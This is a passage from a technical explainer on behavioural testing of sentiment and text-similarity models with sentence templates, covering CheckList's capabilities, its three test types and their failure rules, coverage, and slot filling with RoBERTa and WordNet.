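# Testing sentiment and text-similarity models with sentence templates

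## What a template test is and why accuracy is not enough

A template test checks a language-processing model with many short sentences built from one pattern. The tester writes a sentence with gaps, fills the gaps from lists of words, decides the right answers in advance, and counts how often the model gets them wrong. Much of the published work concerns sentiment classifiers, which label a text as favourable or unfavourable, and similarity models, which score how close two texts are in meaning.

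A typical test sentence is "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't", which a reader takes as mild praise, or at least not as a complaint. *Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) used sentences of this form to test two sentiment classifiers trained on film reviews. One, built on Google's language model BERT, labelled 92.7% of film-review sentences correctly but got 84.8% of the test sentences wrong. The other, built on RoBERTa, a model with the same design but longer training, scored 94.8% on film reviews and got only 7.2% of the test sentences wrong. The classifiers differed by about two points in accuracy on film reviews, but by more than 77 points in failure rate on the test. The BERT classifier made no errors on plain airline sentences such as "That cabin crew is extraordinary", so the switch from films to aeroplanes does not explain the result.

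### What the models take in and return

A sentiment classifier takes in a text and returns a label, usually with a confidence score. Microsoft's commercial service labels each sentence and the whole document as negative, neutral or positive, and gives each of the three labels a score between 0 and 1. Amazon's service has a fourth label, "mixed", according to AWS's *Amazon Comprehend Documentation*. Many research classifiers have only two labels because their training data have only two. The usual source is SST-2, a version of the Stanford Sentiment Treebank with about 67,000 training sentences and 1,800 test sentences from film reviews, each marked positive or negative. A classifier with only these two labels can't return "neutral" when that is the right answer. Ribeiro and colleagues therefore counted a prediction as neutral if the classifier gave "positive" a probability between one third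 and two thirds.

A similarity model takes two texts and returns either a yes/no answer or a score, depending on the data it was trained on. Three datasets recur in this work.

| Dataset | Texts compared | Human answer | Size | Balance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quora Question Pairs (QQP) | Questions from the website Quora | Duplicate or not | Over 400,000 pairs | 63% not duplicates |
| Microsoft Research Paraphrase Corpus (MRPC) | Sentences from online news | Equivalent or not | 5,801 pairs | 68% equivalent |
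| Semantic Textual Similarity Benchmark (STS-B) | Headlines, captions and other sentences | Score from 0 to 5 | About 8,600 pairs | Graded |

The Quora labels have a practical use. People often post a question that the site has already answered in other words. A system that spots the duplicate can send them to the existing answer, as the Center for Data Innovation explains. In the copy of the data hosted on Hugging Face, "Why was Christopher Columbus considered a villain?" counts as a duplicate of a wordier version of the same question. "What is software consulting?" and "What is Software consultant designation?" do not count as duplicates, despite the shared vocabulary.

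STS-B instead measures degrees of overlap in meaning. Cer, Diab and colleagues (2017) compiled it in *SemEval-2017 Task 1*, and their annotators scored pairs of sentences from 0 (no overlap) to 5 (the same meaning). A sentence about a bird bathing in a sink and one about a birdie washing itself in a water basin score 5. "They flew out of the nest in groups" and "They flew into the nest together" score 2. A sentence about a dog running through snow and one about a racing driver in mud score 0. Researchers judge a model on this dataset by correlation, that is, how closely its scores rise and fall with the human ones. *GLUE* (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2018), a benchmark that includes all three similarity datasets as well as SST-2, gives the range as 1 to 5, but the annotators' scale starts at 0.

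STS-B scores similarity on a scale, so turning its scores into yes/no labels requires a threshold. *AutoTestForge* (Xing, Ma and colleagues, 2025) sets it at 2.5. A pair that scores 3 therefore counts as "similar", although the annotators' guide reserves 3 for pairs in which some important information differs or is missing. Someone labelling Quora questions could reasonably call such a pair different, so "similar" is a looser label for a model trained on STS-B than "duplicate" is for one trained on Quora questions.

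### Held-out accuracy

Developers normally judge a classifier by its held-out accuracy. They split a labelled collection into parts, train the model on the largest, use another to choose settings, and keep the last back until the end. Accuracy is the share of correct answers on that last part. It is a useful measure because people wrote the test sentences for their own purposes, and the sentences appear in roughly the proportions in which people wrote them. But accuracy needs a baseline for comparison. If 63% of question pairs are not duplicates, a program that always answers "not a duplicate" is 63% accurate. For this reason, Wang and colleagues also report an F1 score on the two yes/no similarity datasets. F1 combines the share of claimed duplicates that are real with the share of real duplicates that the model finds.

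Ribeiro and colleagues point to two weaknesses that comparison with a baseline does not fix. One is that the test sentences come from the same source as the training sentences and so have the same biases. A later experiment probably shows this effect. In *SynthEval*, Zhao, Köksal and colleagues (2024) tested a large RoBERTa classifier that was trained on 15 sentiment datasets and scored 92.4% on SST-2. On sentences such as "I thought this book was awful. I was wrong." it gave the right answer, positive, only 10.17% of the time. When "nice" replaced "awful", which makes the right answer negative, it was correct 57.29% of the time. They suspect that film critics write more often about films that disappointed them than about films that were better than they expected, so the training data contain fewer examples of the second kind. If they are right, a test set of film reviews also contains few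 such examples, and a classifier can get nearly all of them wrong with little effect on its score.

The other weakness is that accuracy is a single average. SST-2 has about 1,800 test sentences, so a model can misclassify every example of a construction that occurs in 18 of them and lose only one point of accuracy. The average also doesn't show a developer what to fix. The classifier that failed on "I was wrong" made no errors on sentences of the form "This book is not awful", and a developer couldn't have learned either result from a score of 92.4%.

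Scoring the relevant test sentences separately does not always solve this. Ribeiro and colleagues tried it on the SST-2 validation set, where about 18% of sentences contain some form of negation. The BERT and RoBERTa classifiers labelled 91.5% and 93.9% of those sentences correctly, yet both failed simple negation tests. This is probably because a film review with a "not" in it often has other words that reveal the verdict, so a classifier can reach the right label without handling the negation.

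### Black-box testing and templates

Software engineers distinguish between white-box testing, in which the tester reads and uses the program's internal structure, and black-box testing, also called behavioural testing, in which the tester only supplies inputs and checks the outputs. Black-box testing suits language models well because they consist of millions of numbers that nobody can read like program code. A tester can also run the same tests on a model on a laptop and on a paid service whose workings are a trade secret. However, a black-box test can locate a failure but not explain it. Ribeiro and colleagues also note that it cannot directly deal with problems such as wrong labels in the training data.

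A template is a convenient way to produce the inputs. Take the sentence "I {negation} {positive verb} the {thing}." The three gaps in braces are slots, and each slot has a fill-in list:

- negation: didn't, can't say I
- positive verb: love, like
- thing: food, flight, service

Every combination of words gives one sentence, from "I didn't love the food" to "I can't say I like the service", which makes 2 × 2 × 3 = 12 sentences. Each sentence with its expected label, here "negative", is a test case. If the classifier labels nine of the twelve as positive, its failure rate on this template is 75%. Varying the words matters because a model may correctly classify sentences with "didn't" but not those with "can't say I", and a tester who tried only one sentence would miss that. A test suite is a collection of test cases grouped by what they test.

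For a similarity model, the template is a pair of questions, such as "Is {name} a {job}?" and "Is {name} an accredited {job}?" The same name and job fill both questions, and the expected answer is "not a duplicate" because a person can be a teacher without being accredited.

Filling the lists takes imagination, so testers often get help from a masked language model such as BERT or RoBERTa. Developers train such a model by hiding some of the words in ordinary text (15% in the original BERT) and having it predict each hidden word from the words on both sides. For every gap, the model assigns a probability to each entry in its vocabulary. Training then adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the original word more probable, and repeats this over billions of words. Given "I really ___ the flight", RoBERTa produces "enjoyed", "liked", "loved" and "regret". All four roughly fit the gap, but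 they do not all express the same opinion, so a person still has to sort them into positive and negative lists. Developers can also turn the same model into a classifier by adding a small output layer and continuing the training on labelled examples, which is called fine-tuning. RoBERTa therefore appears in this work both as a source of test words and as a model under test.

### From challenge sets to CheckList

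Researchers were testing language systems on purpose-built sentences before any of these models existed. The FraCaS suite of 1996 offered a small, uniform set of examples for testing linguistic theories. Wang and colleagues borrowed its list of phenomena for a hand-built diagnostic set of 1,100 examples, in which a model has to decide whether one sentence follows from another. One example pairs "I have never seen a hummingbird not flying" with "I have never seen a hummingbird." Researchers call such collections challenge sets. They give the author full control over what each example tests, but they are slow to write and therefore small, they resemble everyday text only loosely, and most of them cover only this inference task. Wang and colleagues warned against treating scores on their diagnostic set as a measure of overall performance.

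Software engineers developed metamorphic testing for programs whose correct output nobody knows. A tester may not know the length of the shortest route between two towns, but if the roads are two-way, a route planner must give the same distance in both directions. The test compares two outputs with each other, so it needs no answer key. A tester can check a sentiment classifier the same way by changing the city mentioned in a real tweet about an airline and seeing whether the label changes.

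CheckList, which Ribeiro and colleagues published in 2020, combined these two lines of work. It has simple labelled cases like those in a challenge set, metamorphic checks on unlabelled text, and a list of language skills that helps the tester think beyond the first few ideas. A software tool fills the templates. The code repository, *CheckList* (2020), by Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, also includes their finished test suites, so anyone can run a new sentiment classifier on the same sentences, save its labels and probabilities in a file, and see the failure rates.

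A trial at Microsoft suggests that the method finds bugs that careful conventional testing misses. The company's sentiment team already used public benchmarks and its own test sets, including one for negation, and added examples whenever customers reported a bug. In a session of about five hours with Ribeiro and colleagues, the team thought up roughly 30 tests, ran about 20, and found many bugs it hadn't known about. This account comes from the method's inventors, one of whom worked at Microsoft Research, and they don't say how many bugs the team found. The results for three competing services are firmer evidence, since each failed on 90% or more of the "but it wasn't" sentences.

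### The models under test, then and in 2026

The sentiment models in that first round were fine-tuned BERT and RoBERTa classifiers and the November 2019 versions of Microsoft's, Google's and Amazon's paid services. Later work added BERT variants such as DistilBERT and ALBERT. Xing and colleagues also tried their test cases on large general-purpose models, including GPT-4o.

The services are still available in 2026, but their makers have shifted their attention elsewhere. Microsoft will retire its sentiment analysis on March 31, 2029. Amazon has closed three other features of Comprehend to new customers and recommends large language models in place of two of them, though sentiment analysis is unaffected (AWS, *Amazon Comprehend feature availability change*). Researchers who need sentiment labels now often ask a general model for them. *Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement* (2026),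 a study of what Reddit users think of chatbots, used OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b with a written instruction as its classifier and checked it against 150 hand-labelled posts.

Small fine-tuned models are still used, mainly because they are cheap to run. *UltraBERT* (Park, Lee and Kang, 2026) describes encoders, the class of model that includes BERT, as still essential for work that does not involve writing text, such as searching documents or filtering training data. The smaller of its two new encoders has 150 million parameters, compared with roughly 120 billion in the model from the Reddit study. *Cost-Aware Model Selection for Text Classification* (Valdes Gonzalez, 2026) compared fine-tuned models with larger general ones. On SST-2, a fine-tuned BERT had an F1 score of 94.4, as did Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 with a few worked examples in its instructions. A million classifications cost about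 $8 with BERT and $600 with Claude, and the typical response took 0.15 seconds with BERT and 1.1 seconds with Claude. On longer film reviews, Claude scored 96.5 and the best small model scored 94.8, but Claude cost about 64 times as much. These costs leave out the labelled data and training that a small model needs, and newer general models may well score higher.

A company that runs its own classifier can also freeze it, whereas the provider of a hosted model may change it without notice. A failure rate measured on a hosted model therefore holds only for the version tested. Small classifiers give a probability for every label, which many hosted models do not, and some template tests depend on those probabilities. However, Valdes Gonzalez compares the models only by their scores on held-out data. An F1 of 94.4 on film reviews is a good reason to shortlist a BERT classifier, but it doesn't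 show how the classifier will label a sentence saying that a plane wasn't awful.

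## Deciding what to test and what counts as a failure

Before writing any templates, a tester has to decide which language skills the model needs and what kind of answer counts as a failure. Ribeiro and colleagues arrange these decisions in a grid, with capabilities, such as handling negation, as the rows and three types of test as the columns. A cell can hold several tests or none.

### Ten capabilities

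Ribeiro and colleagues suggest testing at least ten capabilities. The table shows one test of each for a sentiment classifier and one for a duplicate-question detector. The fairness example comes from *Cross-functional Analysis of Generalisation in Behavioural Learning* (Luz de Araujo and Roth, 2023), which reused the same test suites. The other examples come from Ribeiro and colleagues. An arrow marks a change to an existing text, and a dash means that they give no example.

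| Capability | Sentiment test | Similarity test |
|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | "I despised that aircraft": negative | "Is Mark Wright a photographer?" / "Is Mark Wright an accredited photographer?": different |
| Taxonomy (synonyms, antonyms) | – | "How can I become more vocal?" / "How can I become more outspoken?": same |
| Robustness (typos, irrelevant additions) | "no thanks" → "no thakns": label unchanged | "getting lazy" → "gettnig lazy" in one question: answer unchanged |
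| Named entities | "San Jose" → "Denver": label unchanged | "Donald Trump" → "John Green" in one question only: different |
| Fairness | "Hannah is a Christian model" → "Buddhist": label unchanged | – |
| Temporal order | "I used to hate this airline, although now I like it": positive | "Is Jordan Perry an advisor?" / "Did Jordan Perry use to be an advisor?": different |
| Negation | "The food is not poor": positive or neutral | "How can I become a biased person?" / "… a person who is not biased?": different |
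| Coreference (whom a pronoun stands for) | – | Would "he" reject "her"? / Would "she" reject "him"?: different |
| Semantic roles (who does what to whom) | "Some people hate you, but I think you are exceptional": positive | "Does Anna love Benjamin?" / "Is Benjamin loved by Anna?": same |
| Logic | – | Swap the order of the two questions: answer unchanged |

Whether a change should affect a model's output depends on the task. A new place name should not affect the sentiment of a tweet, but two duplicate questions about England stop being duplicates if "England" is changed to "Turkey" in one of them. Some tests are also hard to write well. Xing and colleagues test how sentiment classifiers handle taxonomy by replacing words with synonyms and with broader or narrower terms, and they note that this can turn "delicious food" into "acceptable food". That is much weaker praise, so a classifier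 that changes its label may be right.

Other products need their own lists of capabilities. In *A Case Study of Efficacy and Challenges in Practical Human-in-Loop Evaluation*, Bhatt, Jain and colleagues (2021) tested a Microsoft model that detects offensive content. They first wrote down what the model should flag, with definitions and examples, and used that document to choose which capabilities to test. These included insults to individuals and to groups, violence, sexual content, negation and typos. Some later tools start from a formal specification of each capability instead. Either way, the tester settles borderline labels before seeing the model's answers, so they can't adjust the labels afterwards to suit the model.

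### Three test types and their failure rules

In the rules below, x is the input (a pair of texts for a similarity model), ŷ(x) is the label the model gives x, and p_c(x) is the probability the model assigns to label c for x.

A **minimum functionality test** is a set of simple inputs with known answers. It resembles the unit tests with which software engineers check one small part of a program. If Y is the set of acceptable labels, a test case fails if

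ŷ(x) ∉ Y.

Y usually contains one label. For "The food is not poor," it contains two, positive and neutral, so the tester doesn't have to decide whether the phrase is praise.

An **invariance test** changes an input in a way that should make no difference and compares the labels before and after. If x′ is the changed version and c is the label of the original, the case fails under the rule of Ribeiro and colleagues if

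ŷ(x′) ≠ ŷ(x) and |p_c(x′) − p_c(x)| > 0.1.

The second condition keeps a small change in probability from counting as a failure when the model was undecided to begin with. If a typo lowers the probability of "duplicate" from 0.52 to 0.47, the label flips, but the case passes because the probability has moved by only 0.05. A fall from 0.60 to 0.30 is a failure, while a fall from 0.97 to 0.70 passes because the label stays the same. Luz de Araujo and Roth define the test without the second condition, so they would count the first example as a failure. Invariance failure rates from two studies are therefore comparable only if both used the same rule. A case may contain several changed versions of one original, and under Luz de Araujo and Roth's definition it passes only if the label stays the same for all of them, so the number of versions also affects the failure rate.

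Invariance tests check consistency, not correctness. A classifier that labels a furious tweet as positive both with and without the typo passes.

A **directional expectation test** makes a change that should move the answer in a known direction. If a tester adds "You are lame." to a tweet addressed to an airline, the sentiment should not become more positive. The case fails if

p_positive(x′) − p_positive(x) > 0.1.

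For an added compliment the rule reverses, and the case fails if the probability of "positive" drops by more than 0.1. The tolerance keeps small fluctuations from counting as failures. Neither rule requires the probability to move in the expected direction, so a classifier that ignores the added sentence also passes.

In similarity tests, the expected result is often a fixed label instead. For example, changing England to Turkey in one question makes "not a duplicate" the only right answer. As in a minimum functionality test, the model fails if it gives any other answer, regardless of what it predicted for the original pair.

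The failure rate covers only the cases that a test applies to. For example, one logic test checks that if question A duplicates both B and C, then B duplicates C. This test applies only when the model labels both of the first two pairs as duplicates. In the CheckList software by Ribeiro and colleagues, a custom rule can return "None" when a test doesn't apply, which removes the case from the count. Otherwise the rule returns a positive number for a pass and zero or a negative number for a failure, and the tester can use lower numbers for worse failures.

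A model can do well on one type of test for a capability and poorly on another. Google's sentiment classifier had a failure rate of 0.0% on the minimum functionality test for named entities, but it failed 20.8% of the invariance cases in which Ribeiro and colleagues swapped place names in real tweets. The main work in a minimum functionality test is inventing and labelling sentences, while in the other two types it is writing a program that makes only the intended change to a text.

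### How probabilities affect the rules

Under the rule of Ribeiro and colleagues for sentiment classifiers with only two labels, an answer counts as neutral if

1/3 < p_positive(x) < 2/3.

This makes "positive or neutral" easy to satisfy, since a classifier that gives "positive" a probability of only 0.4, and so favours "negative", still passes. Where the only acceptable answer is "neutral", the test becomes very hard, because the classifier has to give the two labels similar probabilities. Two-label classifiers seldom do. Luz de Araujo and Roth found that a BERT classifier trained on film reviews had an average confidence of 0.97 on the test suite. Ribeiro and colleagues found that BERT failed 94.6% of neutral sentences such as "The company is Australian", while Microsoft's classifier, which has a neutral label, failed none. BERT's failures here probably come from its lack of a neutral label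 rather than from the word "Australian".

High confidence also makes some directional cases impossible to fail. With a tolerance of 0.1, a tweet whose probability starts at 0.9 or above passes the "You are lame." test whatever the classifier does with the insult. A probability of 0.97, for example, can rise by at most 0.03. Luz de Araujo and Roth ran into this problem even without a tolerance. A tester can mark such cases as not applicable so that they don't count as passes.

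They also object to using probabilities to measure the strength of a sentiment. One test puts "I used to think" in front of a statement such as "this is an incredible food" and requires that the classifier's confidence not increase. But confidence may be low because a sentence is ambiguous, and it may be high even when a sentence is only mildly positive. They suggest testing intensity only on models that return a score or a finer set of labels.

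### Matched tests with opposite answers

A model that gives the same answer to every input can still pass many tests. Suppose a tester writes 100 question pairs like "Is Natalie dating Sophia?" and "Is Sophia dating Natalie?", which ask the same thing, and another 100 like "Is Matthew lying to Nicole?" and "Is Nicole lying to Matthew?", which do not. The two templates differ only in the relation, which determines whether the paired questions ask the same thing.

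| Model | Failures on "dating" pairs | Failures on "lying to" pairs | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always returns "duplicate" | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Always returns "not a duplicate" | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| Answers at random, half and half | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| Always answers correctly | 0% | 0% | 0% |

A tester who ran only the "dating" pairs would see no failures from the first model, but adding the failure rates for the two sets reveals the problem. If a model returns "duplicate" for a share q of the pairs in each set, regardless of the relation, it fails 1 − q of the first set and q of the second, which add up to 1. A sum well below 100% is therefore evidence that the relation affects the model's answers, while a sum near 100% is not.

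Ribeiro and colleagues ran both tests on models trained on the Quora data. BERT failed 81.8% of the pairs where order doesn't matter and 71.4% of those where it does. RoBERTa failed 100% of both. RoBERTa's results are hard to take at face value, because they would mean that it distinguished the two kinds of relation perfectly and then gave the wrong answer every time.

The likely explanation is an error in the answer key. Luz de Araujo and Roth found that the released suite labels the "lying to" pairs as duplicates, apparently by accident. If the published figures were computed with that key, RoBERTa answered "not a duplicate" for every pair in both tests, and the actual failure rates on the second test are 0% for RoBERTa and 28.6% for BERT. The failure rates on the two tests then add up to 100% for RoBERTa and about 110% for BERT, so neither model shows signs of using the relation.

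Another matched pair of tests swaps active and passive sentences. "Does Anna love Benjamin?" and "Is Benjamin loved by Anna?" mean the same, while "Does Danielle support Alyssa?" and "Is Danielle supported by Alyssa?" do not. BERT failed 65.8% of the first kind and 97.4% of the second, and RoBERTa failed 98.6% and 100%. For each model, the two rates add up to far more than 100%, which suggests that the answers depended on a misleading feature of the sentences. That feature could be the order of the names, which changes between the two questions about Anna and Benjamin but stays the same between the two about Danielle and Alyssa. With the corrected key, a model that answers "duplicate" when the order stays the same and "not a duplicate" when it changes would produce almost exactly RoBERTa's results on all four tests. This is an inference from the totals, but readers can check it case by case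 against both models' predictions in the CheckList repository.

A model that always gives the same answer passes every invariance test. Luz de Araujo and Roth trained a BERT sentiment classifier further on invariance and directional cases alone, and afterwards it gave almost every sentence within each test set the same label. It labelled 95.18% of the film-review test sentences as negative, although only 47.25% were. On the suite's minimum functionality tests, it labelled just 0.29% as negative, although 43.42% were.

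Labelled tests have the same weakness when every example has the same label. Bhatt and colleagues asked for templates that produce only offensive text, partly because harmless text follows no clear pattern and partly because, for their product, missing offensive text is worse than flagging harmless text. A detector that flagged everything would have passed all their labelled tests. They guarded against this with an ordinary test set of 10,000 texts, about three quarters of them harmless.

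### Levels of coverage

A tester can count coverage by capabilities, by sentence structures within a capability, or by combinations of words in the slots. Capabilities are the easiest to count but the least informative, because test sets that cover the same capability can produce very different failure rates. Bhatt and colleagues had five people write separate sets of 18 to 25 templates for the same model from the same guidelines. The model's average failure rate ranged from 20.05% on one person's set to 38.0% on another's. The gaps within a capability were wider. On negation, the model failed 2.59% of the second person's cases, 18.27% of the third person's, and between 32% and 46% of the first person's, depending on the kind of negation. On violent content, it failed 0.2% of the second person's cases and 20.98% of the third person's.

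Counting sentence structures gives a better picture. Sentiment tests for negation include simple sentences such as "The food is not poor", sentences where the negation comes at the end, and sentences where neutral words separate the negation from the opinion. Ribeiro and colleagues report that Microsoft's classifier failed 18.8% of the first kind, 100% of the second and 98.4% of the third. But a list of structures contains only those its author thought of. Luz de Araujo and Roth point out that the sentiment suite tests whether replacing a person's name changes the label, but has no such test for the names of organisations.

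The number of slot combinations can look impressive, but it is easy to inflate. One template printed by Xing and colleagues produces sentences such as "I don't think, given that I am from Brazil, that I like the flight." The template has three openings, two neutral phrases, two pronouns, eight verbs, three determiners and three nouns, which makes 3 × 2 × 2 × 8 × 3 × 3 = 864 sentences. Doubling the list of nouns would double the total without testing any new structure. The combinations do help locate a failure, for instance if the model gets only the 288 sentences that begin with "I can't say" wrong. Bhatt and colleagues warn that a template with more cases may reveal fewer bugs than a smaller one.

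All three counts can miss capabilities that fail only in combination. A classifier might pass "The food is not poor" and handle typos in plain sentences, yet fail "The food is nto poor", where the typo is in the word that reverses the meaning. Xing and colleagues argue that suites with one capability per test case can overestimate a model because ordinary text requires several at once. Ten capabilities make 45 pairs, so a tester has to choose the combinations that matter most for the product. The suite also needs to keep the two single-capability tests for each pair, to show whether the combination caused the failure.

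Their results only partly support the argument. They added related words, identity phrases, typos and deliberate attacks to cases built from human-written templates. The average failure rate rose from 15.97% to 32.11% for four sentiment classifiers and from 17.83% to 36.82% for four similarity models. However, their method also discards every case that all five of its checking models label as expected. Removing these easy cases raises the failure rate by itself, so the figures don't show how much of the rise came from combining skills.

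### Do the grid and the templates help testers?

Ribeiro and colleagues tested this with 18 people, eight from industry and ten from universities, who all had at least the equivalent of a graduate course in language processing. Each had two hours, including instructions, to test a BERT duplicate-question detector. They could all look at the Quora validation data, and they wrote only minimum functionality tests. One group of six received no further help, another received short descriptions of the capabilities, and the third received both the descriptions and the tools for templates and word suggestions.

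| Average per person | No help | Capabilities | Capabilities and templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests written | 5.8 ± 1.1 | 10.2 ± 1.8 | 13.5 ± 3.4 |
| Cases per test | 7.3 ± 5.6 | 5.0 ± 1.2 | 198.0 ± 96 |
| Capabilities tested | 3.2 ± 0.7 | 7.5 ± 1.9 | 7.8 ± 1.1 |
| Bugs found | 2.2 ± 1.2 | 5.5 ± 1.7 | 6.2 ± 0.9 |
| Total severity | 10.8 ± 3.8 | 21.7 ± 5.7 | 23.7 ± 4.2 |

The list of capabilities seems to have made most of the difference, raising the average number of bugs found from 2.2 to 5.5. Templates added only 0.7 more, although they multiplied the number of cases per test by about 40. The people without help tested vocabulary, taxonomy and robustness, with a few tests of semantic roles, but did not test the other capabilities. Counting bugs may still underestimate the value of templates, because Ribeiro and colleagues observed that people without them often tested the right idea,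 such as negation, with too few different sentences to expose the bug.

With six people in each group, only large differences are good evidence of a real effect. The paper does not define the figures after "±". If they are standard errors, the gap of 4.0 bugs between the first and last groups is about 2.7 standard errors, which chance alone would seldom produce. If they are standard deviations, the evidence is much stronger. Either way, chance could easily explain the gap of 0.7 bugs between the two groups with help.

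The bug count depends on the participants' judgement. They rated the failures from each test on a scale from 1 (not a bug) to 5 (no model with this bug should be in production), and a "bug" in the table is a test rated 3 or higher. Two tests of the same weakness can therefore count as two bugs. Participants may also overrate the severity of failures found by tests they worked on. Someone who had written none of the tests rated the bugs again, and the totals were nearly identical. This makes exaggeration by the participants less likely, but the second rating is also one person's opinion, and nobody measured how often the failures would affect real users of a duplicate-question detector.

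Much of the gain came from writing more tests. The groups found about four, five and five bugs for every ten tests, so each test found only slightly more bugs with help. A list of capabilities probably helps people who are new to a task find substantially more failures in a short time. The study can't show that the gain is nearly threefold in general, or that it would hold for other tasks or for experienced testers.

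The evidence on experienced testers comes from a five-hour session in which Microsoft's sentiment team found new bugs in its own product. About half of the team's ideas were minimum functionality tests, and the rest were split about evenly between the other two types. Some ideas went beyond the tests that Ribeiro and colleagues had prepared but deliberately not shown the team. The team tested hashtags such as "#IHateYou", implied negation such as "I wish it was good", and complaints that depend on what a customer expects, such as a room with no air conditioning. It also proposed comparing single sentences with whole paragraphs. Afterwards, the team said it had tested negation more thoroughly than before and would make the method part of its development cycle.

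The session had no comparison group, and five hours of concentrated testing by any method might have found new bugs. The method's inventors were also in the room to write the code. Writing templates alone is harder. The five template writers in the study by Bhatt and colleagues had a similar level of training, and each needed between half a day and two days. They found it difficult to invent templates from scratch, and they could not tell which templates were good without immediate answers from the model.

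## Writing a template and filling its slots

To build a template, a tester can start with an ordinary sentence that the model might get wrong, mark the words that can vary, list the possible replacements for each, and check that the expected answer holds for every combination.

### From one sentence to 864

Suppose a tester wants to know whether a sentiment classifier still notices a negation when other words separate it from the opinion. A suitable sentence is "I don't think, given that I am from Brazil, that I like the flight." The opening has to remain a negation and "like" has to remain a positive verb, though other words could do either job. The remark about Brazil can be anything that expresses no opinion. The pronoun, the determiner and the noun hardly matter. Only "given" and the "that" after the second comma stay fixed, because they hold the sentence together. Xing and colleagues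 write the result as

`{neg}, given {neutral}, that {i} {pos_verb_present} {the} {air_noun}.`

with the label "negative" and six lists:

| Slot | Number of entries | Entries, in alphabetical order |
|---|---|---|
| neg | 3 | I can't say; I don't think; I wouldn't say |
| neutral | 2 | my history with airplanes; that I am from Brazil |
| i | 2 | I; we |
| pos_verb_present | 8 | admire; appreciate; enjoy; like; love; recommend; value; welcome |
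| the | 3 | that; the; this |
| air_noun | 3 | flight; pilot; seat |

The 864 sentences cover every combination. Each verb appears in 108 of them, and each verb-noun pair appears in 36.

The template's label has to be right for all 864 sentences, and the only way to find out is to read some of them. "I can't say, given my history with airplanes, that I recommend this flight" sounds natural, but "I don't think, given that I am from Brazil, that we admire that seat" sounds unnatural because the speaker changes from "I" to "we" halfway through, as happens in half of the sentences, and because people rarely admire seats. A reader would still take the second sentence as unfavourable, so the label holds, but a model's failure on a sentence that nobody would write is weak evidence of the errors customers will see.

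"I can't say, given that I am from Brazil, that I love the flight" sounds natural, but a person can like a flight without loving it, so "neutral" is also a reasonable prediction. The tester can drop "love", which removes 108 sentences, or accept "neutral" as well as "negative". Odd pairings such as "enjoy the pilot" are harder to remove because a template combines every verb with every noun. Testers usually split the template into two, one about people and one about things, each with its own verbs.

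Ribeiro and colleagues' CheckList software has notation for some common difficulties. The slot `{a:profession}` adds the article that matches the word, giving "a doctor" but "an accountant". The slots `{male1}` and `{male2}` draw two names from the same list, and a setting removes sentences in which both names are the same. The software comes with lists of names, cities, countries, nationalities, religions and sexual orientations. Names and cities are also listed by country, so a tester can give French people French home towns. The names come from Wikidata, a public database, so they lean towards those of people with a Wikipedia article.

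### Getting words from a masked language model

For other slots the tester has to supply the words, and a masked language model can suggest some. In the mask template "I really {mask} the flight", the software ranks words by the probability the model gives them in that gap. Since the suggestions include "regret" as well as "loved", the tester sorts them by hand into positive, negative and neutral lists. A verb such as "booked" would go into the neutral list. The tester then names the lists and can use them in other templates.

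A word list can be reused in a new template only if the template needs the same form of the word. "Enjoyed", "liked" and "loved" are in the past tense, so "I didn't {positive verb} the food" would become "I didn't enjoyed the food". Xing and colleagues avoid this by including the tense in the slot's name, `pos_verb_present`. A tester can also keep a separate list for each form, or ask for new suggestions in the new sentence.

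Suggestions don't need sorting when another word in the template already makes the sentence positive or negative. In "This is a good {mask}", "good" does this, so almost any noun will work. For this sentence and its variants with "bad", "great" and "terrible", the software's first suggestions are "idea", "sign", "thing", "example" and "start". They are still worth a quick check, because "a great loss" and "a great shame" are negative. Sorting is also unnecessary when the hidden word carries no opinion. Ribeiro and colleagues use RoBERTa to replace words such as "the" in real tweets. For example, a complaint about "the nightmare" becomes one about "our nightmare", and they expect the label to stay the same.

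In one of their similarity tests, they deliberately change the meaning of a Quora question by keeping only its first word and the names and letting RoBERTa fill in the rest. For example, a question about getting a US visa if Donald Trump is elected becomes "Will the US accept Donald Trump?", so the right answer for the pair is "not a duplicate".

A template can contain several masks. For example, "This is a good {mask} {mask}" produces "history lesson", "chess move" and "news story". Programs usually keep a few good candidates for one mask and then look for the best word to pair with each. Choosing the best word for each mask separately might produce "history move", and trying every pair is impractical because a vocabulary of 50,000 entries has 2.5 billion pairs.

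### Adding WordNet

WordNet is a database of English in which linguists have grouped words by meaning and linked them to their opposites and to broader and narrower terms. It doesn't account for the sentence in which a word appears, so a program that picks related words from WordNet without checking the context could turn "The food is poor" into "The food is impoverished", because "poor" can also mean short of money. A masked language model such as RoBERTa estimates how well a word fits the sentence, but not how the word relates to the one it replaces. Ribeiro and colleagues therefore use WordNet to find synonyms and RoBERTa to select those that fit.

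Xing and colleagues use RoBERTa to score the original word and each candidate, and keep a candidate only if the difference between the two scores is below 1. They also limit narrower terms to those fewer than three levels down in WordNet. They don't define the RoBERTa score, but if it is the natural logarithm of the probability, a difference of 1 means that one word is about 2.7 times as probable as the other. Comparing scores only partly solves their problem of "delicious food" turning into "acceptable food", because both adjectives fit the sentence and the score does not measure how strong the praise is.

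WordNet can also help remove bad suggestions. *Lexical Substitution is not Synonym Substitution* (2025) describes a method that shows RoBERTa the masked sentence together with the original, so the model can take the hidden word into account. Even then, many suggestions were antonyms or wrong grammatical forms of the original word. The researchers used WordNet's lists of related words, including antonyms, to remove unwanted candidates.

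### Widening finished sentences

Masking can also vary the words that a template leaves fixed. Xing and colleagues generate 500 sentences from each template and pick 20% of them at random. They mask five random words in each of these sentences to create new mask templates, and RoBERTa-large then produces ten new sentences from each.

Their description does not make clear whether they hide the five words together or one at a time. If they hide them together, each of the 100 chosen sentences becomes one mask template, and the original template gains 100 × 10 = 1,000 sentences. If they hide them one at a time, it gains 100 × 5 × 10 = 5,000. The kinds of sentence would also differ, because hiding five words together removes more than a third of the 14-word sentence about Brazil, while hiding one leaves it nearly intact. They also don't say whether the ten new sentences are the most probable ones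 or a random sample.

Random masking can hit the words that determine the label. In the Brazil sentence these are mainly "don't" and "like". The chance that a random five of the 14 words include at least one of the two is

1 − C(12,5)/C(14,5) = 1 − 792/2002 ≈ 60%,

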